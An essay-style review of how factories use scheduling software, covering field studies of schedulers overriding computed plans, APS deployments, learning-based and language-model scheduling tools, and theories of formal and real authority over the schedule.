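The failure happened in a large department with a transfer line, a row of machining stations that pass each part along automatically. Such a line can be scheduled as a single machine. Changeover time depended on both the product before and the product after.

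Suppose the line makes gears P, Q and R. Changing between P and Q takes one hour, and so does changing between Q and R, but changing between P and R takes four. The software schedules them in the order P, Q, R, which needs two hours of changeovers. If the blanks for Q arrive late and the supervisor runs R before Q, the changeovers take five hours, and the line stands still for the extra three.

Hodgson calls the solution for this department valid, so in his view the problem was implementing it. The successful case was a department with several centerless grinders, which finish round parts, working in parallel. This may be one reason the outcomes differed, though that is an inference and not Hodgson's explanation. If one of eight grinders has to wait for blanks, the other seven keep running, so failing to plan for late blanks does less damage there than on a transfer line.

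Mathematical difficulty is a less likely reason, because both scheduling problems are hard. Finding the best order on a single machine with such changeovers is as hard as finding the shortest route through a list of towns, and dividing jobs among parallel machines is hard too. With one failure and one success, any other difference between the departments, including who supervised them, could also be the cause.

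Other early accounts attribute success to the way the software developed. *Interactive Scheduling of a Generalized Flowshop. Part II* describes a system for a naval facility that overhauled aircraft. Its designers let the system evolve because many earlier attempts to schedule production by computer had failed. They also had to reconcile what managers wanted from computed schedules with what a computer could do.

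The American Olean Tile Company kept changing its planning system for four to five years after the system's designers first described it. According to *A Note on the Growth of a Production Planning System*, the company replaced one static annual optimization model with several dynamic ones and improved its forecasts and inventory planning. The system planned production and distribution, so the case shows how a company kept computed plans useful, but not how schedulers treat a sequence of jobs. The improvements may also be a result of the system's use rather than its cause, since companies are more likely to keep improving a system that people already use.

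### The site where schedulers deleted the plan

Wiers and McKay devote only two sentences to the site where schedulers deleted the software's plan every morning. Their wording suggests that they were told about this and did not see it themselves. They do not name the industry or the program, explain the deletions, or report any results.

The plan may have been useless, or it may have been mostly usable but harder to correct than to replace. In a hypothetical case, a plan contains 60 jobs, 20 of them in the wrong place. If moving a job on the screen takes two minutes, because the scheduler first has to make room for it, correcting the plan takes 40 minutes. If placing a job on an empty chart takes half a minute, starting again takes 30 minutes.

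If a plan was too hard to edit, the scheduler would delete it even when two-thirds of it was right, and a researcher measuring the share of the plan accepted would record zero. The vendor might then work for a year on a better algorithm when the schedulers needed a better editing screen. Someone could have found out which was the problem by comparing the deleted plan with the one the schedulers made that morning.

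### Nine years at one plant

Kenneth McKay and Vincent Wiers describe a nine-year field study with visits to the plant every week or two. The plant's job shop supplied parts just in time to an assembly area. Several people at different levels shared the planning and scheduling of the job shop, while one person did all of it for assembly. McKay and Wiers designed a single system for that person that covered every level, and the software changed as the plant did.

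Wiers and McKay started their design from how the schedulers talked. They had noticed that "job", "crew" and "shift" meant different things in different factories. They studied the production control staff much as an ethnographer studies a community, and used the schedulers' own terms on the screens.

At one field site, people described the load on a machine in four ways, and the software accepted all four. It converted them internally to a common measure, so that someone who saw a load of 2,200 for one day could also see where the number came from.

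For example, suppose each person in a crew of four makes 550 pieces a day, and a line runs at 275 pieces an hour for eight hours. Both produce 2,200 pieces a day. If one member of the crew is sick, the first calculation gives 1,650 and the second still gives 2,200. A scheduler who sees only the total can't tell whether it needs correcting.

The job shop system's menus listed the tasks that the scheduler did at particular times, such as 6:00, 6:30, 7:00 and 8:00 in the morning, rather than listing functions as a word processor does. The flow shop system showed different menus on Fridays and on the first of the month. If nobody had used it on the first, it adjusted the menus for whoever opened it later. The time-based menus also helped a manager or a substitute take over when the regular scheduler was ill or on vacation.

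Schedulers modified about 30 percent of the job shop's reports each day, some only slightly and others more. These were changes to computed output, unlike most of the decisions that McKay had recorded for his thesis. But the figure is a percentage of reports, not jobs. If each report listed 20 jobs, changing one job in every modified report would affect 1.5 percent of all the jobs, and changing ten would affect 15 percent.

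The figure does not measure dissatisfaction either, because a modified report may mean that the system worked as its designers intended. The job shop had many problems that no database fully described, and most of the development work went into supporting the scheduler's knowledge without getting in his way. For such shops, Wiers and McKay suggest that the program make only a simple first plan, for example by taking jobs in order of priority and scheduling each as early as possible, and that the scheduler have good tools for changing it. They do not report whether the scheduler's changes improved deliveries or costs.

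### Lying to the computer

One of those tools was the ability to "lie to the computer", which the schedulers used routinely. Schedulers need it for cases like the two-stage machine, which ran two jobs at once against the rules in the database.

If schedulers can't override the program's data, it rejects the assignment. It then can't print the paperwork for the floor or show how the second job affects the rest of the day. The scheduler has to bypass the program, and anyone who reads the computed schedule is reading the wrong one. If the program accepts the false entry, the working schedule stays in the system, where other people can see it.

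Software that accepts everything a scheduler enters is a weaker defense against mistakes. It will not stop him if he breaks a rule by typing machine 12 instead of machine 21. Wiers and McKay allow a scheduler to issue an infeasible plan, provided that he does so knowingly.

A program could help by requiring confirmation of the exception and removing it when the job ends. A permanent change to the database would be riskier, because the next day's plan might assign two jobs to a machine that mechanics have since bolted back together.

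### Seeing how the program made the plan

In the nine-year study, three levels of management above the scheduler also read the plans. The scheduler trusted the system, but the second-level manager did not, and he kept questioning whether its plans were feasible. The designers responded with special reports and a display that let readers expand or collapse the information behind each decision. They do not say whether he stopped questioning the plans, or how often he was right.

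The manager and the scheduler were judging the same plans, so the quality of the plans cannot explain why they disagreed. They probably disagreed because the manager mainly saw the finished plans, while the scheduler could also see how they were made. The scheduler was trained in the program's decision rules and could choose how much to leave to them. He could make a single decision himself, apply a group of rules to part of the schedule, or let the program make many decisions at once.

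The manager lacked what Wiers calls transparency, meaning that users can see how the program arrives at its plan. In his 1997 thesis, he argued that transparency matters most where people often have to reschedule, because they experience an opaque program as an obstacle. But showing everything doesn't solve the problem, because schedulers do not want details about parts of the shop that are running smoothly. In the *Handbook of Production Scheduling*, MacCarthy lists a lack of transparency among the old faults of MRP that still affect company-wide planning systems.

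The developers of a scheduling program for an animal-feed mill discovered the value of transparency by accident. They had added a display that showed the program placing one task after another, to help them understand its behavior themselves. According to van der Krogt and colleagues, a user saw the display running and liked it, and the company insisted on having it in the final version. The researchers also recommend a chart on which the user can freeze parts of the schedule and let the program rearrange the rest, because this increases confidence and makes corrections easier.

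Heider, Albrecht and colleagues, in *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, make a similar argument about AI in production planning. They expect such systems to assist a person who remains responsible for the decision and needs to understand a suggestion before accepting it. Their study concerns stakeholders' views, whereas the findings from the feed mill and the nine-year plant come from real projects. However, neither project compared a transparent program with an opaque one in the same factory. Transparency may also lead users to reject more suggestions, because they can see bad assumptions and have good reason to correct them.

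### Where computed plans worked

The *Handbook of Production Scheduling* describes two installations that went well, both for processes in which a computer has a natural advantage. One is the optimization model for the six production lines at the Coors can plant, and the other is the program that sped up daily scheduling at a Japanese steel plant.

At the can plant, the main thing to avoid was easy to state and to count. A line that makes a million cans in eight hours makes 125,000 an hour, so if a label change stopped it for half an hour, the plant would lose 62,500 cans. Two unnecessary changes per line per week would cost 750,000 cans across the six lines. A planner can see that label changes are expensive, but comparing all the ways of dividing the labels among six lines is work for a computer. (The half hour is invented, and the real cost also includes scrap.)

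The steel plant's program let schedulers edit at any stage of the computation, which is more useful than editing only at the end. If the program first assigns batches of steel to the casters and then puts them in order, a scheduler who knows that one caster needs repair can correct the assignment before the program works out the order. If he could edit only at the end, he would have to discard that order, just as the schedulers who deleted their plans discarded all of the program's work.

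At the steel plant, the measured saving of two and a half hours a day was in the work of making the schedule. It does not show that the plant produced more, or how often the scheduler used his right to edit. Similarly, a low computed cost at the can plant applies only to the plan until the lines have run it.

Some conditions for using the software successfully recur in these histories. The process has to stay stable for as long as the plan covers, which fits the distinction between smooth and sociotechnical shops. Wiers and McKay add that a program helps most when there are very many workable schedules and the best one is not obvious. Their examples are process plants with many product combinations, and groups of automated cells that offer many routes through a well-understood process. The program must also produce a schedule in time for people to act on it, and users must be able to correct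 it.

The objective also has to fit the people who will carry out the plan. Van der Krogt and colleagues worked with a maker of mobile network equipment that was replacing its production line with separate teams. The company could use three teams that each made one group of products, or two teams that each made two groups and finished just as soon. It preferred three teams for the first few months so that everyone could get used to the new arrangement. A program that minimized the number of teams would have chosen the two-team schedule, which the company did not want yet.

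Designers wrote many of these accounts themselves or supplied the information in them, and they choose which projects to write up. Suppose 50 of 100 installations succeed, and designers write up one in ten successes and one in fifty failures. Readers would then find five successes and one failure, and may conclude that more than 80 percent of installations succeed.

Researchers who study schedulers have the opposite bias, toward failures, because a plan that somebody deletes every morning is more interesting than one that workers follow. At the nine-year plant, McKay and Wiers both designed the software and reported how people used it. Hodgson partly remedied the problem by publishing the failure beside the success, but two cases can't show how often either happens.

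### After an APS goes live

The nine-year plant had software made for it, but most companies that buy an APS get a package that a vendor has to adapt to their factory. Earlier studies had found small or even negative returns from such systems, and Kjellsdotter Ivert and Jonsson (2011) asked why in *Problems in the onward and upward phase of APS system implementation*. The "onward and upward phase" begins once the system is in routine use and the company should be benefiting from it.

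*APEX* summarizes a study of three manufacturers that had trouble with data and model design, depended on consultants, and put a great deal of work into running the system. Some changes to the algorithms required the vendor's help. The nine-year plant also depended on outside experts, but they came every week or two, so they could add a missing rule without waiting for the next consulting contract.

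The three manufacturers used their APS for tactical planning, which covers weeks or months. *APS for tactical planning in a steel processing company*, which followed a high-end steel producer for several years, is also about planning at that level. Planners at this level can often wait for better data, unlike a scheduler who has to tell an operator what to run next.

*To digitalize or not?* (Eriksson et al., 2022) examines a manufacturer's introduction of an advanced planning and scheduling (APS) system in relation to physical flow boards, on which people plan by hand. The system received new data once a day, but conditions changed during the day, and employees repeatedly overrode its plans.

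If a program takes in new data at 6:00 every morning, a machine that fails at 9:00 stays in the plan as available for another 21 hours. In a plant that works from 6:00 to 22:00, with changes spread evenly over the day, a change waits an average of 16 hours to enter the program. By then people have usually dealt with it. Many of these overrides may therefore have repaired plans that the factory could no longer run, and a better optimizer would not have prevented them. Distrust and organizational difficulties also affected how people used the system.

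A factory without scheduling software has a different problem. It needs to know what the software should improve on. In *Production scheduling in electrical switch manufacturing*, Stenvall (2025) advised a company where several people made scheduling decisions every day without a common system. He points out that such informal arrangements have usually adapted to the factory. New software has to perform better than these arrangements, and the people who run them will stop using it if they don't see it as an improvement.

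Stenvall did not measure how well the informal arrangements worked, because they were spread over too many people. So the company will find it hard to tell whether a new system has helped. He tested a scheduling tool in the company's existing ERP software and checked, for example, how setup times changed when he inserted or removed a job. He also estimated from past records how often disruptions would upset a schedule. He proposed three approaches, because none was clearly best.

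A 2010 case study by Moscoso and colleagues suggests that informal scheduling can do harm. The company they studied did not plan in detail and employed "order chasers" to push urgent orders through the factory. Its plan treated all orders alike and assumed fixed lead times, but in practice the factory kept postponing other orders to make way for urgent ones. The researchers suspected that this added to the backlog and made service worse. Each intervention may have helped one customer, but nobody coordinated the chasers with the planners or measured the harm to other customers.

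### Recent deployments and tests

Newer scheduling software often includes machine learning, which derives scheduling choices from past data or simulated practice. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) looked for cases in which people used such software in real operations, and classified 101 studies from a search that ran to August 2026. Only four learning-based systems had documented routine use. They were used in assembly planning, photolithography (printing circuit patterns on silicon), other chip production, and the cracking of naphtha in a chemical plant. For comparison, the paper also included a system at the disk-drive maker Seagate in which a conventional optimizer keeps control of the schedule.

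| Installation | Documented use | Control over the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Lenovo, assembly | Four plants with 43 lines | Planners review schedules, change them by hand and have the program replan |
| Photolithography in a chip factory | One year, with published comparisons for four months | The system compares a learned schedule with one based on rules |
| Seagate, chip production | Continuous since June 2022 | Operators monitor it, after local trials and a gradual extension |

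Liu and colleagues chose the studies for what they could teach, so four in 101 is not an estimate of how common such systems are. They also warn that routine use does not mean automatic scheduling. At Lenovo, the clearest example, planners can change every schedule before the lines run it. The published account shows that a large manufacturer uses computed plans in its daily work. It does not report how often planners had to intervene or whether they always did so in time, so it can't be compared with the 30 percent of modified reports at the nine-year plant.

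The studies of these installations appeared between 2022 and 2024. Two more recent systems were still being tested when their designers described them. *APEX*, published in September 2026 by two employees of a German software firm, describes a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to let a planner ask the scheduling program in ordinary language for a new rule, a changed objective or a comparison of alternatives. The firm tried eight such requests three times each on a small invented factory. Independent checks of the saved models and schedules showed that the system carried out the request correctly in all 24 sessions.

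If the sessions had been independent, 24 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12 percent. The uncertainty is greater because three attempts at the same request are not independent. Still, the idea addresses an old complaint. Boasson's scheduler worked around a program that lacked most of his constraints, and the scheduler with the two-stage machine had no time to change the database. If people can add a rule in a sentence, they may have to give the program false information less often. The test does not show whether a scheduler under pressure at 6:30 in the morning would phrase the request correctly, or notice if the program had interpreted it wrongly.

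In *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (2025), Nasuta, Cisi and colleagues came closer to a factory trial by showing their schedules to car industry experts in 16 test sessions. Their program first assigns batches of parts, such as doors and hoods, to production lines. It then assigns workers to the lines, considering medical restrictions, experience and preferences, so that the same people don't always get the unpopular work. The designers had first tried to solve both problems together, but the program often couldn't find a workable schedule in a practical amount of time.

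The experts rated both parts of the program as effective, but they objected that it finished some work much too early. The formula it minimizes explains why:

$$Z = w_c\,C_{\max} + w_\tau \sum_g \max(0,\; e_g - d_g)$$

Here $C_{\max}$ is when the last batch is finished, $e_g$ is when batch $g$ is finished, $d_g$ is its due date, and the two weights $w$ set the balance between finishing everything soon and finishing each batch on time. A batch of doors due on day 10 adds nothing to the second term whether it is ready on day 2 or day 10, so the formula doesn't penalize storing the doors for eight days. A third term, $w_e \sum_g \max(0,\; d_g - e_g)$, would penalize this. The experts also wanted workers to change lines less often.

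Such sessions can reveal omissions with little effort before a factory depends on the program, as early prototypes did in van der Krogt and colleagues' projects. They are weaker evidence that anyone would follow the schedules. An expert who approves a schedule in a test does not have to replace a sick worker, explain a late delivery, or run the plan after half a day of changes on the floor. Nasuta and colleagues collected opinions of proposed schedules, whereas the accounts of the nine-year plant and of Lenovo describe what people did with schedules they had to use.

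## Who holds authority over the schedule

Even a schedule that the factory can run may depend on several people. A program or a person proposes it, someone approves it (if only by not objecting), and someone has to get it carried out. Someone may also change the constraints or goals behind it, for example by allowing overtime or a late delivery.

In a hypothetical packaging plant, the scheduling software proposes running a bakery's cartons first on Tuesday, and the production manager approves this at the morning meeting. The shift supervisor is short of an operator and starts with a dairy's cartons instead. The supervisor therefore determines what the plant makes that morning, although the manager has the official authority to decide.

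In the factories that researchers studied, schedulers held some of these powers and shared or lacked others.

| Power | Where the scheduler had it | Where others had it or shared it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a schedule | At the circuit board factory, the scheduler built it himself | At Lenovo, a program computes it |
| Approving it | At Lenovo, planners review the program's schedules | At the cutting-tool maker, a committee of managers approved it every week |
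| Changing constraints or goals | At the nine-year plant, schedulers could enter assignments that broke the database's rules | At the chemical company, a scheduler had to ask a sales representative to delay orders |
| Getting it carried out | At Boasson's chemical plant, the scheduler took the schedule to the floor himself | At the cutting-tool maker, workers followed it without enforcement |

The schedulers at Lenovo and the nine-year plant worked with plans computed by software. Those at the circuit board factory, the cutting-tool maker and Boasson's plant made their own plans, so they had authority over scheduling in general, not over a program's proposals.

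New software can also change who proposes the schedule. MacCarthy describes Vernon's 2001 study of a lingerie factory where a production manager compiled the schedule. After the factory introduced MRP, the manager and the line supervisors compiled it together, and the process became more transparent. MRP leaves sequencing to people, so the software had not simply taken over the manager's task.

### Official authority in a planning hierarchy

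*Hierarchical production planning* (1989) describes planning areas that follow the company's organizational units and exchange information through controlled interfaces. Wiers and McKay point out that dividing planning this way gives each level of the hierarchy official tasks, with their own scope, authority and responsibility.

At the top level of planning, marketing, production and finance agree on deliveries, capacity and stock for the coming months. The levels below manage materials and short-term capacity within those limits, then release work to the factory floor. MacCarthy considers this arrangement reasonable because it breaks a very complex problem into manageable parts, protects the factory from too many short-term changes, and lets each level make some decisions by itself.

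In 1995, McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott published a review of whether hierarchical planning suited modern manufacturing. Wiers and McKay cite the review for the criticism that companies that adopt hierarchical planning usually end up scheduling hierarchically whether or not it fits the factory. Most companies have fairly rigid structures, so official responsibility for each decision stays the same when the problems change.

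Suppose a planner gives a scheduler 40 hours on a press to make 100 brackets and 60 covers, at 15 minutes each. On Tuesday an engineer changes the design of the covers, and each now takes 20 minutes, which brings the work to 45 hours. The scheduler may put the jobs in any order, but no order removes the extra five hours. Officially, only the planner can reduce the quantities or pay for overtime, and the next planning meeting is on Friday.

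The scheduler can wait for the meeting and miss the target, or ask the supervisor today for five hours of overtime. If the supervisor agrees, the two of them have made a decision that the hierarchy assigns to someone else. Such decisions will be more common where products, machines and orders change more often. MacCarthy likewise asks whether a hierarchy slows decisions by repeatedly sending them upward.

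The criticism is weaker for a stable plant, where the work seldom exceeds the limits set above. Moving decisions downward also has a drawback. The order chasers in the previous section acted quickly and locally, but may have made the backlog worse because nobody coordinated them. Researchers would have to compare similar factories that gave their schedulers different official powers to find out which danger is greater.

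### Four kinds of control

In his 1997 thesis, Wiers described what planners, schedulers and dispatchers can control in more detail than an organization chart would. He distinguished four kinds of control:

- Detailed control is matching particular work with a machine and a time. In McKay's thesis, the scheduler used it when he forced a job into a specific place because of a crew's attitude during training.
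- Direct control means that the schedule goes to the people below without anyone in between, and they turn to its maker for answers. Boasson's scheduler had this when he took his printed schedule to the floor.
- Restricted control covers matters that a person can influence only by asking, such as material and capacity. The scheduler who asked a sales representative to delay some orders had restricted control over demand.
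- Sustained control means following the work and stepping in when it departs from the plan. The scheduler in McKay and Buzacott's study did this every morning when he checked the last 24 hours' production and rearranged the coming work.

The boundaries between the kinds of control are blurry, and Wiers and McKay call their scheme preliminary and exploratory. A scheduler may have direct control over Monday's work but only restricted control over the overtime it needs. The scheme also has no separate category for approval. At the cutting-tool maker, a committee had to approve the scheduler's proposals before they reached the floor, so on a strict reading he lacked direct control, even if the committee accepted everything he proposed.

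### When the manager knows less than the scheduler

A committee that accepts everything has the right to decide but may have little influence. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a superior who knows too little to choose well accepts a subordinate's proposal if the interests of the two are not too far apart. The theory is about organizations in general and does not cover scheduling software.

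The model has a superior and a subordinate, here a manager and a scheduler. Both can try to find out what the options would bring. The manager succeeds with probability $E$ and the scheduler with probability $e$, and a higher probability costs more effort. The manager has formal authority, so there are three possibilities:

1. If the manager finds out, she chooses the option she likes best. It is worth $B$ to her and, on average, $\beta b$ to the scheduler.
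2. If only the scheduler finds out, he proposes the option he likes best and she accepts. It is worth $b$ to him and, on average, $\alpha B$ to her.
3. If neither finds out, they do nothing, because a blind choice could turn out very badly, and both get zero.

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are at most 1 and measure how well each side's favorite suits the other. With $g_M$ and $g_S$ as the costs of effort, the manager and the scheduler can expect

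$$u_M = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_M(E)$$

$$u_S = E\beta b + (1-E)\,e\,b - g_S(e)$$

If $E = 0.2$ and $e = 0.9$, the manager chooses in 20 percent of cases, the scheduler chooses in 72 percent ($0.8 \times 0.9$), and nobody does anything in the other 8 percent. The scheduler has most of the real authority despite having no formal authority.

The manager could look into more decisions herself, but the scheduler would then have less reason to make an effort. An increase in $e$ is worth $(1-E)b$ to him, which falls by half if $E$ rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Suppose $e$ also falls by half, to 0.45. The table shows what the manager can expect, with nothing deducted for her own effort.

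| How well the scheduler's favorite suits the manager | She rarely looks into it ($E = 0.2$) | She often does ($E = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Well ($\alpha = 0.8$) | $0.776B$ | $0.744B$ |
| Badly ($\alpha = 0.3$) | $0.416B$ | $0.654B$ |

If a manager's interests are close to the scheduler's, she does better by leaving most decisions to him, even apart from the time she saves. If they want different things, she benefits from looking into more of the decisions herself, unless that takes too much effort.

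Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including overloaded superiors, urgent decisions and several superiors who would have to agree before intervening. The decision was urgent at the factory where the scheduler had twenty minutes before the morning production meeting, and a manager there could hardly have worked out an alternative in time.

In the model, a scheduler may also have reason to keep information to himself. If he tells the manager something that makes it easier for her to investigate, she will overrule him more often. He gains from telling her only if $\beta > e$. With $e = 0.9$, her choice would have to be worth more than 90 percent as much to him as his own. This could be one reason McKay's scheduler kept several versions of the schedule, though McKay's observations do not establish the motive.

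### Breakdowns in the French tobacco factories

The French sociologist Michel Crozier found workers whose power came from something only they could do. In the years before his 1964 book on bureaucracy, he studied organizations including a bank, some insurance companies and several factories of the state tobacco monopoly, according to *Michel Crozier's Long March*. His studies did not involve scheduling software.

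At the tobacco monopoly, rules determined how people did their jobs, who got which job and who moved when a job opened up. In the chapter *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, Crozier explains that such rules protect people from their superiors' whims but also take away most of the superiors' power. Directors and their assistants had to settle shop problems they could not know firsthand. Crozier argues that other power relationships develop around whatever the rules leave uncertain.

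In the tobacco factories, the rules could not prevent machine breakdowns. *Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, a teaching case based on Crozier's research, describes workshops with 60 to 120 production workers and about a dozen maintenance workers. Each maintenance worker was solely responsible for three machines. If a machine stopped for less than an hour and a half, the production workers had to work harder to make up the lost output. If it stopped for longer, they could be sent to less attractive, worse-paid work or moved to other machines by seniority.

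The production workers therefore depended on one particular person for a quick repair. The shop foremen supervised the production workers, but the maintenance workers reported to a technical engineer. Only 33 percent of the production workers said the maintenance workers did what they could to repair machines quickly. Nearly half of the maintenance workers called the foremen incompetent. A third of the foremen thought the same of the maintenance workers, and another third would not answer.

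These figures are more direct evidence of resentment than of power. The survey did not measure how long repairs took or whether maintenance workers delayed any on purpose. Maintenance workers also led the two unions, to which 75 percent of the production workers belonged, so they had another source of power besides the machines. Still, a worker who was the only one able to restart a machine would have a strong position even without a union.

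The manager in Aghion and Tirole's model lacks information that she could get by making an effort, whereas Crozier's foreman could see that the machine had stopped but had nobody else to repair it. A screen with up-to-date stock figures might therefore weaken a scheduler whose authority rests on knowing the stock, but it would do little to weaken one whose authority rests on a supplier's willingness to do him a favor.

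### Does the scheduler have the real authority?

Much of the evidence suggests that schedulers hold authority over the schedule. Most of the Nottingham schedulers received a computed schedule, but they were the ones who got it carried out. The planners in Fransoo and Wiers's study neglected many MRP proposals, and at one site schedulers reportedly deleted the whole plan every morning. McKay found that schedulers had a lot of private information, which would explain why managers usually let them do this.

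But the scheduler's authority is narrower than these cases suggest. He has limited control over material and capacity, so he may be free to reject a computed plan but lack the steel to run a better one. A scheduler who fully controls the order of jobs but has no say in the amount of work may have little influence on whether customers get their orders on time.

Managers can also intervene. At the nine-year plant, a manager two levels up kept questioning whether the plans were feasible, although the scheduler trusted them. In the simplest version of Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who lacks the facts accepts what the subordinate proposes. The manager's questioning doesn't fit that version unless it was a way of getting the facts.

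A manager who finds a mistake may also be too late to correct it. Aghion and Tirole describe arrangements in which the subordinate can start without permission and the superior can stop the work afterward, at some loss. In a hypothetical case, a press is already running when the manager sees the schedule, and changing the job would take three hours of set-up. He leaves the schedule alone if his preferred job would save two hours, but overrules the scheduler if it would save six. The scheduler can therefore settle small matters, but not large ones, by starting early.

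The claim that the scheduler holds real authority would be doubtful if managers regularly reversed his decisions on matters they cared about, or if workers on the floor regularly departed from his schedule. It would also be doubtful if a substitute without his knowledge and contacts made much the same schedules with much the same results. A company could check this when the regular scheduler goes on vacation, though a slow period would not be a fair test.

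### Is authority spread over many people?

Several studies describe decisions that no scheduler could have made alone, such as delaying an order at the chemical company. In Harvey's study of twelve companies, production supervisors did some of the planning, and MacCarthy notes that some of this work was not officially recognized. He also cites a survey by Halsall and colleagues in which just over 60 percent of the companies had someone whose main responsibility was scheduling. At the others, scheduling was presumably a smaller part of someone's job.

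Operators have authority of their own because they are close to the machines. Wiers and McKay say operators can often react to trouble faster and better than the scheduler. For shops where the crew can solve most problems, Wiers and McKay suggest that the schedule give each job a recommended time and, ideally, limits on how far operators may move it. An operator might, for example, have official authority to start a 10:00 job any time between 9:00 and 11:00. Starting it at noon would depart from the schedule, though perhaps for a good reason.

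Operators can also cause trouble by following instructions too closely. Crozier describes French public employees who protested by following every rule exactly, which stopped the work. In the earlier example of three jobs and a late operator, a crew that followed the computed order strictly would have left the machine idle for three hours. A scheduler who relies on operators' judgment has to accept that they will sometimes decide to depart from the schedule.

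Shared authority is a plausible reading of all this, but it can be too easy to confirm. Many people affect any schedule, so an observer who counts everyone with some influence will always find authority spread widely. A better test is to record disagreements and who got their way. An invented record of 40 disagreements shows why the subject also matters:

| Subject | Disagreements | The scheduler got his way |
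|---|---|---|
| Order of jobs | 20 | 17 |
| Overtime and delivery dates | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 21 |

The scheduler nearly always decides the order of jobs and seldom decides anything else, although the total suggests that he and the others are about equally powerful. If he won most disagreements on every subject, the case for shared authority would be weak, however many people he talked to each day. The record would still understate the others' power, because a scheduler who expects the sales manager to refuse may never ask.

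Companies can also officially divide authority over the schedule among several people. MacCarthy summarizes Slomp's long-term case studies of flexible manufacturing systems, which are groups of automated machines that can make a variety of parts. Even these systems needed a great deal of human involvement, and Slomp set out several ways to divide planning, scheduling and sequencing among the team that ran the machines. It may not be useful to call any one member of such a team "the scheduler".

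### What influence does the software keep?

A program can affect the schedule even if people are free to change any part of it. At the nine-year plant, about 70 percent of the program's reports went out unchanged each day. If a planner at Lenovo had time to examine only the urgent jobs, the program would in effect determine the schedule for the rest.

An unchanged report doesn't prove that the program influenced the schedule, though, because the scheduler might have put the jobs in the same order himself. In that case, the program saved him some work without affecting what the factory did. A researcher could test for influence by preparing two starting plans that score equally well but place, say, ten jobs differently, and choosing between them at random each morning. The starting plan matters if the final schedules usually keep the placing the scheduler was shown, rather than coming out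 the same either way.

The data on the screen may matter more than the plan. Someone walking through the factory can see that a machine has stopped, even if the program still lists it as available. The chemical company's schedulers, who worked away from the plants, depended more on the system and other people for information. The program probably had little influence on Boasson's scheduler, who used it only as a "clipboard".

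Schedulers who deleted a plan may still have relied on the program's stock figures and due dates when they wrote their own. The accounts do not show whether they did. If they got this information elsewhere instead, the site would be strong evidence that the software had no lasting influence.

Where a program does influence the schedule, some of the authority belongs to the people who chose its objective and settings. They may have made those choices years ago, and may have been consultants who have since left. A planner who accepts a computed sequence for 70 housings is following their choices, whether or not she knows about them. She may be free to reject the sequence but have no access to the settings that will produce a similar one next week.

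The evidence best supports the view that authority is divided by subject. Schedulers have the most say over the order of jobs in the next few days and the response when something goes wrong. Sales staff and managers have more say over dates and capacity, and operators over what happens at the machine. Routine work that nobody has time to check mostly follows the program's schedule. The balance differs between factories, and no study measured all of these influences in a single factory.

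### The right to edit a schedule and the means to use it

A company can give its scheduler permission to change anything in the computed schedule, but how much she can change also depends on her time, knowledge and contacts.

If a scheduler has twenty minutes before the production meeting and each change takes two minutes, she can make ten changes. If 25 jobs are in the wrong place, 15 will stay there, and a log will record that she accepted them. A faster editing screen would give her more real authority over the schedule, even if her formal rights stayed the same.

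More time doesn't help a scheduler who lacks the relevant facts. Wiers and McKay cite Wagenaar and colleagues (1990), who compared a person's reasoning to a beam of light on a screen. The width of the beam is how much the person can think about at once, and some of the information may be missing even where the light falls. Better displays can help a scheduler compare more jobs at a time, but they won't show that the supplier is about to run out of steel unless somebody has entered that information.

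A scheduler may know what is wrong with a schedule and be unable to fix it. She can easily move a job to Thursday in the software, but the change works only if the customer agrees to wait and the supervisor has a crew that day. MacCarthy describes how schedulers build networks of people they can bargain and exchange favors with, and says that a scheduler's perceived status affects how well this works. A newcomer with the same software access as a twenty-year veteran can therefore get a different answer from a supplier. MacCarthy asks how new recruits are supposed to acquire these networks.

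Schedulers' confidence with computers may also affect whether they use their authority to change the schedule. In a 1995 survey of 450 computer users in Finland, Igbaria and Iivari found that people who believed they could master computers used them more, and that experience and support from their organization strengthened this belief. They did not study schedulers, but a scheduler who is afraid of damaging the plan may leave a bad assignment alone, or write a better one on paper, even though the company allows her to change it.
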